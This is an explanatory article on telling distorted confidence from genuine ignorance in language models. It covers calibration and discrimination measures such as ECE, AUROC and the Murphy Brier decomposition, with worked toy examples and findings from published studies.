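# Distorted confidence or genuine ignorance: how to tell what a language model's stated confidence hides

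## What a confidence report can get wrong

A large language model is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which their developers have trained further to answer questions. A chatbot's right and wrong answers look much the same, so anyone who has to act on one would like to know how likely it is to be right. Models readily give a probability, but a model may write "95% sure" beside every answer in a batch and get 60% of them right.

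Two different faults can produce that record. The model may have good information about which of its answers are right but report it on a distorted scale, like a thermometer that rises with the temperature but has misprinted markings. Someone with a set of questions and their correct answers can then work out how often the model is right at each stated confidence level and correct for the distortion. Or the model may have no such information, in which case no correction will help anyone pick out the 60%.

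Preference training takes a model that has already learned from text and trains it further on human or machine judgements of which answer is better. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions matched its accuracy closely before post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, and much less closely afterwards. This raised the question of what had gone wrong, since post-training could have either distorted the model's probabilities or destroyed the information they reflected about which answers were likely to be right. Developers have published little since then that would help settle it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5,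 Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence rating from a model is to ask for one. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) prompted models for a best guess together with a percentage in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA test of short factual questions. Other researchers show the model its own finished answer and ask for a rating. The prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) asks for a number from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). Stated confidence works with any model that can follow an instruction, and it is usually the only kind a user sees. But the model generates the digits "95" by the same process that generates the answer, and nothing guarantees that they track any quantity inside the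 network.

A model also produces a measure of confidence without being asked for one. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one its output layer assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, the token probability of "B" is the confidence in B. For a longer answer, the token probabilities can be multiplied, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Researchers often take the geometric mean instead, here about 0.71, so as not to penalise length. Both figures describe a string of words, which is not quite the same as describing whether the answer is right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer in different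 words; the model still assigns the two strings separate probabilities.

An answer's token probability also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the prompt, for five open models on four question sets. The average probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Researchers therefore need to report which prompt they used when measuring the probability.

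Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed a model a question and a proposed answer, often one the model had just produced, and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. They used the token probability of (A) as a measure of the model's confidence and called it P(True). This avoids the paraphrase problem because the verdict is a single token however the answer is worded. But without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was close to 50% for typical answers, and the models tended to rate their own answers as plausible.

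Sampling agreement measures confidence without asking the model to assess itself. Wei and colleagues asked a model the same question 100 times, with the usual randomness switched on, and used the share of the most frequent answer as the confidence, so 80 identical answers gave 0.80. Accuracy rose with that share in every model they tested, and the two roughly matched for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The percentages that models stated were consistently too high. The method requires many runs per question, and somebody has to decide when two wordings count as the same answer. It can also fail badly on a popular misconception, because a model may repeat the same wrong answer all 100 times.

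*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence in one particular answer, which is the concern here, from uncertainty, the spread over all possible answers. Repeated samples also show this difference. Suppose 60 samples out of 100 agree. The other 40 may all give the same alternative answer, or they may give 40 different ones. Confidence in the leading answer is 0.60 in both cases, but uncertainty is much higher in the second.

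Different measures of a model's confidence often disagree. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found stated confidence nearly uncorrelated with both sampling agreement and a signal read from inside the network. No measure is clearly the best, either. On 50 hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gives rank correlations with correctness of 0.31 for sampling agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But a different metric on the same questions put stated confidence ahead, and with so few questions the order could easily be due to chance. A claim that a model is overconfident is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which measure of confidence it uses.

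### Four models and a thousand questions

Take 1,000 questions, of which a model gets 600 right. The questions fall into three groups. For 400 of them the model's answer has a 0.9 chance of being right, for another 400 the chance is 0.5, and for the remaining 200 it is 0.2, which gives 360 + 200 + 40 = 600. Within a group, nothing anywhere marks out the answers that will turn out right. Now imagine four models that give exactly the same answers and differ only in their confidence:

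- Model A tracks the groups, but states 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80 for them.
- Model B always states 0.60 and has no internal signal about which answers are right.
- Model C always states 0.95, although its hidden states (the arrays of numbers that the network computes on the way to its output) separate the three groups.
- Model D always states 0.95 and has no internal signal.

None of the four is realistic, but between them they cover the cases that matter, and the standard measures treat them in instructive ways.

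### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if, for every value p, a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Model B is perfectly calibrated because it states 0.60 a thousand times and is right 600 times, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

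B lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the scale used. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary models. The first always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. The second is right only 80% of the time, but reports 95% confidence on its correct answers and 60% on its errors. The second model is worse calibrated, but its confidence is more useful because it is lower on every error.

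To make a reliability diagram, the evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots the share of right answers in each bin. The points all fall on the diagonal when calibration is perfect, and overconfidence puts points below it. Model B appears as one point on the diagonal, and models C and D as one point well below it, at confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.60. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so the points along a diagonal may represent only a handful of answers while nearly all the others are in a single bin.

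Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \rvert$$

Here n is the number of answers and n_m is the number in bin m. Model D has one bin, so its ECE is |0.60 − 0.95| = 0.35. Model A's three groups give an ECE of 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.336. The two scores are nearly equal, even though A's stated confidence sorts its answers and D's never changes. Model B has a perfect ECE of zero.

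AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect separation. Models B, C and D produce only ties, so they score 0.5. Model A's 600 right and 400 wrong answers form 240,000 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 161,600 of them and ties in 60,800, so A's AUROC is (161,600 + 30,400) / 240,000 = 0.80. It would still be 0.80 if A had stated the true chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels.

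Because AUROC doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, it is useful for working out what a change in method has done. When Kim and Kang measured token probability on the original prompt instead of the bare question, its average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Rescaling the scores cannot raise AUROC, so the prompt must have changed which answers ranked above which. By contrast, when Kadavath and colleagues added worked examples to the P(True) prompt, calibration improved, but the separation of right from wrong samples changed much less.

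The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\text{confidence}_i - \text{outcome}_i)^2$$

At a stated confidence of 0.95, the penalty is 0.05² = 0.0025 for a right answer and 0.95² = 0.9025 for a wrong one. Model D is right 60% of the time, so its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025 = 0.3625. Under this rule, a forecaster minimizes the average penalty by stating the true chance.

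| Model | Stated confidence | Internal signal | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 | separates the groups | 0.336 | 0.80 | 0.324 |
| B | always 0.60 | none | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| C | always 0.95 | separates the groups | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.3625 |
| D | always 0.95 | none | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.3625 |

B has a better Brier score than A, even though A's numbers are the only ones in the table that would help a person decide which answers to check. The score combines the effects of scale and ordering, and here A's bad scale hurts its score more than its good ordering helps. Splitting the score into its parts shows the size of each effect.

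### Ignorance of the answer, and ignorance of one's own reliability

A model that gets every question wrong and gives each answer 0% confidence is useless as a source of answers, but its confidence is accurate. Its ECE and Brier score are both 0, and its AUROC is undefined because there are no right answers to compare with the wrong ones. Its only fault is that it doesn't know the subject. Model D knows far more, with 600 right answers, but a reader can't tell from its stated confidence which answers those are.

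Psychologists have long made these distinctions in people. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish task performance from metacognitive sensitivity (discrimination) and from metacognitive bias, the overall tendency towards high or low confidence. They also describe a case where discrimination is impossible. Someone who guesses blindly between two options will be right half the time, but cannot tell by introspection which answers are right. The best available report is then "50%" every time. An AUROC of 0.5 can therefore mean either that the model had a signal its stated confidence didn't convey, or that it had no signal to report.

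Task performance can also distort the measurement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know (2026)* points out that on a task with 80% accuracy, a model that always replies "yes" when asked if it knows the answer will seem to be 80% accurate about what it knows, even without any self-knowledge. AUROC is less vulnerable to this, since a constant reply scores 0.5, but task performance can still affect it. Fleming and Lau note that the same person will seem to have better insight on an easy task than on a hard one, and *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) argues that comparisons between AI systems have to allow for this too. If two models differ in ability, a gap in their AUROC scores may reflect that difference rather than a difference in self-knowledge.

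High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is informative. Cacioli measured how well token probability separated right from wrong answers to trivia questions in four models of seven to nine billion parameters. Gemma-2, the most accurate at 62.7%, had the lowest AUROC, 0.760, while the base version of Llama 3, the least accurate at 47.8%, had the highest, 0.847. Earlier versions of the paper reported that ranking the models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was, but that result disappeared once Cacioli corrected a flaw in the automatic grading. In the corrected results for a second question set, there is no rank correlation between the two. Four small models are too few to settle how accuracy and the informativeness of confidence are related in general.

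Genuine ignorance here means that there is no usable information, anywhere the evaluator can look, about which answers are right. Models B and D are both ignorant in this sense. B happens to state the right constant, 0.60, and D the wrong one, 0.95. Changing D's constant to 0.60 would turn D into B, but it wouldn't make any single answer easier to trust. Model C is different because its hidden states distinguish the three groups, even though its stated confidence does not.

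Yet models C and D produce identical text. They give the same answers to the same 1,000 questions and state 0.95 confidence in each, so any statistic computed from their stated confidence is the same for both, and asking a million more questions of the same kind would not change that. Telling them apart takes another kind of evidence, such as the results of a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to predict which answers are right. An evaluator who sees only the text cannot use the information C holds about which answers are right, and would have to treat C exactly like D.

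## Splitting a score into calibration and discrimination

Model B has a better Brier score than model A, 0.240 against 0.324, although only A's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms: one for calibration, one for discrimination, and one that depends only on how often the event happens.

### Murphy's partition

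Group the answers by stated confidence. In group k the model states confidence p_k and gets a fraction a_k of the answers right. A right answer costs (1 − p_k)² and a wrong one costs p_k², so the average penalty in the group is

$$a_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-a_k)p_k^2 = p_k^2 - 2p_k a_k + a_k$$

Adding and subtracting a_k² turns this into

$$(p_k - a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$$

The first term is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and it is zero if the model states a_k as its confidence. The second is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which stays the same whatever single confidence the model states for the whole group. In model A's first group, with confidence 0.99 and accuracy 0.9, the two terms are 0.0081 and 0.09.

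Now average over the groups, writing w_k for a group's share of all answers and ā for the overall accuracy. By the law of total variance, the average variance within groups plus the variance between the groups' accuracies equals the overall variance, ā(1 − ā). The average variance within groups is therefore the overall variance minus the variance between groups, and the score becomes

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

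*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out this algebra in a few lines, and *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives it through total variance. Forecasters usually call the first term "reliability", which is confusing because a higher value means a less reliable forecast. "Uncertainty" here means only the variance of right and wrong outcomes, not the spread of a model's possible answers, and equals 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all four models.

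For model A, miscalibration is 0.4 × 0.09² + 0.4 × 0.45² + 0.2 × 0.60² = 0.156. Resolution is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.072. The score is then 0.156 − 0.072 + 0.24 = 0.324, as before.

| Model | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.156 | 0.072 | 0.324 | 0.168 | 0.336 | 0.80 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.50 |
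| C | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.3625 | 0.240 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.3625 | 0.240 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Resolution is zero when every group has the same accuracy. It reaches its maximum, the uncertainty term, when each group is entirely right or entirely wrong. A's resolution of 0.072 is 30% of that maximum, and no confidence signal could achieve a higher resolution on these questions, because nothing distinguishes the answers within a group.

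The recalibrated scores in the table come from replacing each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that confidence. Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, showed that Murphy's terms are differences between the scores of three forecasts: the original confidence, the recalibrated confidence, and a constant equal to the overall accuracy. For model A these scores are 0.324, 0.168 and 0.240. Miscalibration is how much recalibrating improves the score, 0.324 − 0.168 = 0.156. Resolution is how much the recalibrated confidence improves on the constant, 0.240 − 0.168 = 0.072.

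Recalibration can remove only the miscalibration term. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves this for any function of the reported confidence, so relabelling A's three numbers cannot bring its expected score below 0.168. For models C and D the minimum is 0.240. Part of C's minimum is grouping loss, because its hidden states distinguish answers that share a stated confidence of 0.95. The partition describes only the confidence signal that the evaluator puts into it.

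### What total scores and ECE leave out

After recalibration, A scores better than B (0.168 against 0.240), although the raw Brier score and ECE both ranked B ahead. So neither raw score can show whether a model's confidence is distorted or uninformative. ECE measures only the calibration term, in absolute rather than squared form, and the Brier score adds the two terms together, so a large calibration term can hide the discrimination term.

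The same reversal turns up in real data. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, had a small version of Google's Gemma-2 model answer 10,705 questions, nearly all of which came with a passage containing the answer. It got 81% right. They compared eight confidence signals with a constant set to the overall accuracy, before and after Platt scaling, which fits a single S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities. Four of the eight show the pattern:

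| Signal | ECE | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Model grading its own answer | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

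Stated confidence tied for the lowest ECE of the eight signals but had the least resolution. The probe's ECE was three times as high, and its raw Brier score only matched the constant's, but after rescaling it had the best Brier score of all. The probe was badly scaled because Alves and Vermeersch had given correct answers less weight in training and graded the training answers more strictly than the test answers, and both choices pushed its scores down.

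A poor total score can also hide a useful signal. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the reasoning model Qwen3-14B on NQ-open, a set of factual questions. Its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.416, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50%. But its AUROC was 0.705, so its stated confidence distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well despite being badly calibrated.

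Comparing total Brier scores is also misleading when models differ in accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a language-model benchmark, uses the average Brier score and interprets lower values as better calibration. Its baseline is a model that guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time, which gives a score of 0.1875. Model B scores 0.240. Both are perfectly calibrated and have no resolution, so their scores differ only in the uncertainty term, which is largest at 50% accuracy and shrinks towards either extreme. The random guesser scores better only because its 25% accuracy is further from 50% than Model B's accuracy is.

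*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) proposes a summary score that adjusts for this by subtracting miscalibration from resolution and dividing the result by uncertainty. The score generalises the R² of ordinary regression. Model B scores 0, while model A scores −0.35 before recalibration and 0.30 after it. Dividing by uncertainty makes scores on easy and hard question sets easier to compare, but A's raw score still combines calibration and discrimination, so the separate terms are still needed.

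### The same split for every proper score

The same is true of other scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each pair of a stated probability and an outcome. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster who believes the chance of an event is p minimizes their expected penalty by stating p. It is *strictly proper* if p is the only statement that does so.

Some reasonable-looking penalties don't qualify, such as the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. For an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right, stating confidence x has an expected penalty of 0.6(1 − x) + 0.4x = 0.6 − 0.2x. This is lowest at x = 1, so the rule rewards a forecaster for claiming certainty.

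Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score splits into Murphy's three terms. The general version replaces squared distance with a divergence, the extra expected penalty for stating p rather than q when the true chance is q. Miscalibration is the average divergence of each group's stated confidence from its accuracy. Resolution is the average divergence of the overall accuracy from each group's accuracy. Uncertainty is the expected score of a forecaster who always states the overall accuracy.

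The logarithmic score, for example, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, model A's terms are 0.56 − 0.17 + 0.67 = 1.06, and model B scores 0.67. A's disadvantage is larger here because this score penalizes confident errors more heavily. A single wrong answer at 100% confidence makes the average infinite. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from solar-flare forecasting, in which the Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts ranked third of four on the Brier score and had an infinite logarithmic score. Language models often state 100%, so the Brier score is more practical for stated confidence.

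Bröcker also explains why B can get a better total score than A. One forecast is *sufficient* for another if someone who sees only the first could reproduce the statistical behaviour of the second, using random draws where necessary. A is sufficient for B, since anyone can ignore A's number and write down 0.60. Bröcker proves that the sufficient forecast always has at least as much resolution. But if the forecasts are miscalibrated, the sufficient one can still get the worse total score.

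### Pooling in place of bins

Models A to D use at most three confidence levels, but token probabilities almost never repeat. If every answer forms its own group, each group's accuracy is 0 or 1, so resolution equals uncertainty and any signal appears to discriminate perfectly. Evaluators avoid this by sorting answers into bins. Some use bins of equal width, while *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of language models' self-assessments, uses bins with roughly equal numbers of answers.

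The number of bins can matter a good deal. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted reliability diagrams for 86 rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different pictures with 9, 10 and 11 bins. Siegert explains that binned terms also don't quite add up to the Brier score, because they describe each bin's average confidence instead of the individual confidence values.

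Their alternative, CORP, determines the groups from the data, assuming only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. It uses isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing curve that fits the outcomes best in squared error. An algorithm called *pool adjacent violators* computes this curve by going through the answers in order of confidence. Whenever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two and gives every answer in the merged group the group's average outcome. It then compares the merged group with the one before it and merges again if the order is still violated.

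Six answers are enough to show the procedure:

| Stated confidence | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the first merge | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| After the second merge | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

The wrong answer at 0.8 follows a right answer at 0.7, so the algorithm merges the two and gives both the value 1/2. That is below the value of 1 at confidence 0.6, so the algorithm merges all three answers and gives each 2/3. The remaining values are in order, so the algorithm stops.

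The terms are again differences between Brier scores, which are 0.192 for the original confidence, 0.111 for the pooled values, and 0.222 for the constant 2/3. Miscalibration is 0.192 − 0.111 = 0.081, discrimination is 0.222 − 0.111 = 0.111, and uncertainty is 0.222. CORP's discrimination term corresponds to Murphy's resolution. The two decompositions agree exactly when confidence takes a few distinct values and accuracy never falls as confidence rises, as in models A to D.

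CORP has no settings to tune, so two evaluators with the same data get the same terms. The terms always add up to the score and are never negative. *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* (Brümmer and du Preez, 2013) proved that one pooled fit is the best order-preserving recalibration for all the usual proper scores, so an evaluator can switch from the Brier to the logarithmic score without refitting. In simulations by Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, the pooled curve was closer to the true accuracies than binned estimates at every sample size tested.

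CORP assumes that accuracy does not fall as stated confidence rises, so it misses a signal that reliably points the wrong way. Suppose model A stated 0.80 for its most accurate group and 0.99 for its least accurate. Murphy's resolution would still be 0.072, because the three groups still differ in accuracy. CORP would pool all three at 0.60 and report no discrimination. AUROC would be 0.20, and a value that far below 0.5 shows that stated confidence still carries information about accuracy, but in reverse.

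### Better calibration, worse forecasts

A recalibration method can lower calibration error by discarding discrimination. If all of model A's answers went into one bin and each was given the bin's accuracy, 0.60, as its confidence, A would become B, with an ECE of zero. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) found a less extreme example in published work on image classifiers.

An earlier study by Gupta and Ramdas had compared ways of recalibrating classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. By their measure of calibration error, the winner was histogram binning applied to each class separately. This method divides the probability scale into bins and replaces every probability in a bin with the frequency observed there. Resin took the same predictions from seven classifiers and decomposed the Brier score with isotonic regression.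 The averages for CIFAR-10, with scores multiplied by 100, were:

| Method | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.781 | 0.063 | 8.282 | 95.1% |
| Histogram binning | 1.832 | 0.009 | 7.177 | 89.0% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.779 | 0.027 | 8.248 | 95.0% |
| Smoothed isotonic regression | 0.764 | 0.047 | 8.283 | 95.0% |

Histogram binning cut miscalibration by 86% but more than doubled the Brier score. The damage was worse on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. Isotonic regression also merges some probabilities, so it lost a little discrimination. Its smoothed version draws sloping lines between the merged groups, so different inputs keep different outputs. This version had the best overall score on both collections.

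The definition of calibration affects how much of the harm counts as lost discrimination. Binning each class separately produces class probabilities that may not sum to one. When Resin used a stricter definition, which considers all the class probabilities together, much of the increase in the Brier score moved into the miscalibration term, though the total increase was the same.

Recalibration is less risky for a language model that gives one confidence per answer, because changing the confidence doesn't change the answer and so can't reduce accuracy. But it can still reduce resolution, so a paper that reports a lower ECE after recalibration should also report a proper score or AUROC.

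### How many questions an evaluator needs

All the figures for models A to D assume the evaluator knows each group's accuracy exactly. With real data, the evaluator has only a sample, and sampling error affects each measure differently.

ECE is biased upwards. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 200 answers with confidence values close to 0.6, and an evaluator sorts them into ten bins of 20. By chance alone, the accuracy in a typical bin will differ from the average confidence by about 0.09. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, and the measured ECE will be about 0.09 even though the true ECE is zero. Using more bins increases the bias. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that the bias also depends on a model's accuracy, so it can distort comparisons between models.

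Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating classifiers whose true calibration error they knew. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect miscalibration only if it exceeded 10 percentage points. Detecting 2 points took more than 10,000 answers. Bins with equal numbers of answers gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width, which remain the common choice. A wide bin can also make the estimate too low by averaging out overconfidence at one end and underconfidence at the other.

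The distortions in models A and D, around 35 points, are far above these limits. Small differences can mislead, for example when someone claims from a few hundred questions that a prompt reduced ECE from 0.08 to 0.05.

CORP avoids the choice of bins but has an upward bias too, because it fits the curve to the same outcomes that it then scores. The six answers above make this easy to see. There are 15 ways to arrange two wrong answers among six. If confidence had nothing to do with correctness, all 15 would be equally likely, and the average discrimination term would be 0.064. Four of the 15 arrangements reach 0.111 or more, so the discrimination in the example is no evidence of anything. For n answers with distinct confidence values, the average term from pure chance is

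$$\text{uncertainty} \times \frac{\tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n}{n-1}$$

At 60% accuracy this is 0.006 for 200 questions and 0.0016 for 1,000, both small compared with model A's 0.072. An evaluator can check the size of the bias in a given data set by shuffling the confidence values among the answers many times and recomputing the discrimination term each time. The miscalibration term has the same upward bias, since both terms subtract the same overly good recalibrated score, and the two biases cancel in the total.

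In *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024) defend fitting and scoring on the same data when the purpose is diagnosis. But a claim about how well recalibrated confidence will perform on new questions needs separate data. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) makes the same distinction, treating a pooled fit to the test labels as an ideal reference that a fit to other data would not match.

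The bootstrap is the usual way to get error bars on any of these measures. The evaluator draws a new sample of questions with replacement, keeping each question's answers together. They then recompute the measure, including the isotonic fit, and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval. Resampling individual answers would make the intervals too narrow, because a model that doesn't know a fact will tend to get it wrong every time. Xi and colleagues took ten answers to each of 1,000 questions, and those 10,000 answers carry much less information than answers to 10,000 separate questions would.

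When two models answer the same questions, the bootstrap should also keep their results paired. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which scores language models on prediction-market questions, resamples whole markets and computes the difference in Brier score on each draw. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. The bootstrap doesn't remove bias, so an interval for the discrimination term can lie entirely above zero even when the signal is worthless. The shuffling test is the better way to check whether the signal has any value.

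AUROC has no such upward bias, and its sampling error is well understood. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, note that it is the same quantity as the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney statistic, which statisticians have long used to compare two groups. For a signal with no discrimination and no ties, the standard error with R right and W wrong answers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{R+W+1}{12\,R\,W}}$$

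With 200 questions and 60% accuracy, R is 120 and W is 80, so the standard error is 0.042 at a true AUROC of 0.5 and about 0.03 at 0.80. Two hundred questions are plenty to distinguish model A from a model with no discrimination, since 0.80 is about seven standard errors above 0.5. They are too few to distinguish an AUROC of 0.80 from one of 0.75, at least without paired data. Alves and Vermeersch had this problem with the 164 questions in their test set that came from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. The probe scored 0.62 there and the model's grading of its own answers scored 0.66, but the intervals overlapped, at 0.53 to 0.70 and 0.58 to 0.73. On the full set of 10,705 questions, the probe was clearly ahead, by 0.88 to 0.72.

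Small samples are especially poor for showing that a signal carries no information. An observed AUROC of 0.50 on 200 questions is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.42 to 0.58. Alves and Vermeersch measured an AUROC of 0.57 for stated confidence, and a signal that weak would more often than not miss statistical significance in a sample of 200. An evaluator needs about 1,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.55.

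## What a single monotone mapping can repair

Recalibration can remove miscalibration, which makes up 0.156 of model A's Brier score of 0.324, but it cannot add resolution. The simplest recalibration applies one mapping to every stated confidence. Whether one mapping is enough to remove the miscalibration depends on how stated confidence relates to the true chance of being right.

### Distortions that keep the order

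Suppose an answer has a chance q of being right and the model states a confidence of g(q). The distortion g is *strictly increasing* if a higher q always produces a higher stated confidence. It is *non-decreasing* if a higher q never produces a lower stated confidence but may produce the same one. Both are monotone. Model A's distortion is strictly increasing, since 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99.

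A strictly increasing distortion leaves AUROC unchanged, because it keeps the answers in the same order. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) lists this among the measure's basic properties. Resolution doesn't change either. Answers that shared a number still share one, and answers with different numbers still differ, so the groups and their accuracies stay the same. (If the evaluator uses bins, the estimate may move a little as answers cross the bin edges.)

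*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that the same holds for anyone who accepts a model's answers only above some confidence threshold. With model A, a user can accept 400 answers with 10% wrong, 800 with 30% wrong, or all 1,000 with 40% wrong. Applying a strictly increasing mapping to the model's stated confidence changes the thresholds but not these options.

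A strictly increasing distortion can also be inverted, because each stated number corresponds to exactly one true chance. Someone who knows the distortion can read 0.99 as 0.9, 0.95 as 0.5 and 0.80 as 0.2.

A flat stretch in the distortion makes that impossible. Suppose model A stated 0.99 for both of its two more accurate groups and 0.80 for the third. Its AUROC would fall from 0.80 to 0.67 and its resolution from 0.072 to 0.040. The best relabelling would give all 800 answers in the merged group a confidence of 0.70, and the Brier score would be 0.200 instead of 0.168. Model C is the extreme case because its distortion is flat everywhere.

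Rounding also creates flat stretches. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among options supplied by other software and gives each a probability rounded to two decimal places. In roughly 75% of its answers, one option had a probability of 1.00, and a user can't tell whether it was 0.995 or 0.99999 before rounding. Rounding lost little information in this case, because 724 of the 728 Portuguese answers at 1.00 were right.

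### From good ranking to a repairable scale

Evaluators who find a high AUROC and a high ECE in the same data often conclude that the model's scale is distorted and that a fitted mapping will repair it. This inference relies on four premises:

1. The AUROC reflects real information about which answers are right.
2. Accuracy rises with confidence over the whole range.
3. The type of mapping that the evaluator fits can come close to the right curve.
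4. The relation between confidence and accuracy will be the same on the questions where people use the repaired confidence.

An evaluator with enough questions can easily check that the AUROC reflects real information, but that information need not be a probability that the model computed and then misreported. If a model did better on short questions, for example, question length would also partly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and an evaluator could recalibrate length into a reasonable confidence score. A successful repair therefore shows that the stated number is informative, but not that the network contains an undistorted version of it.

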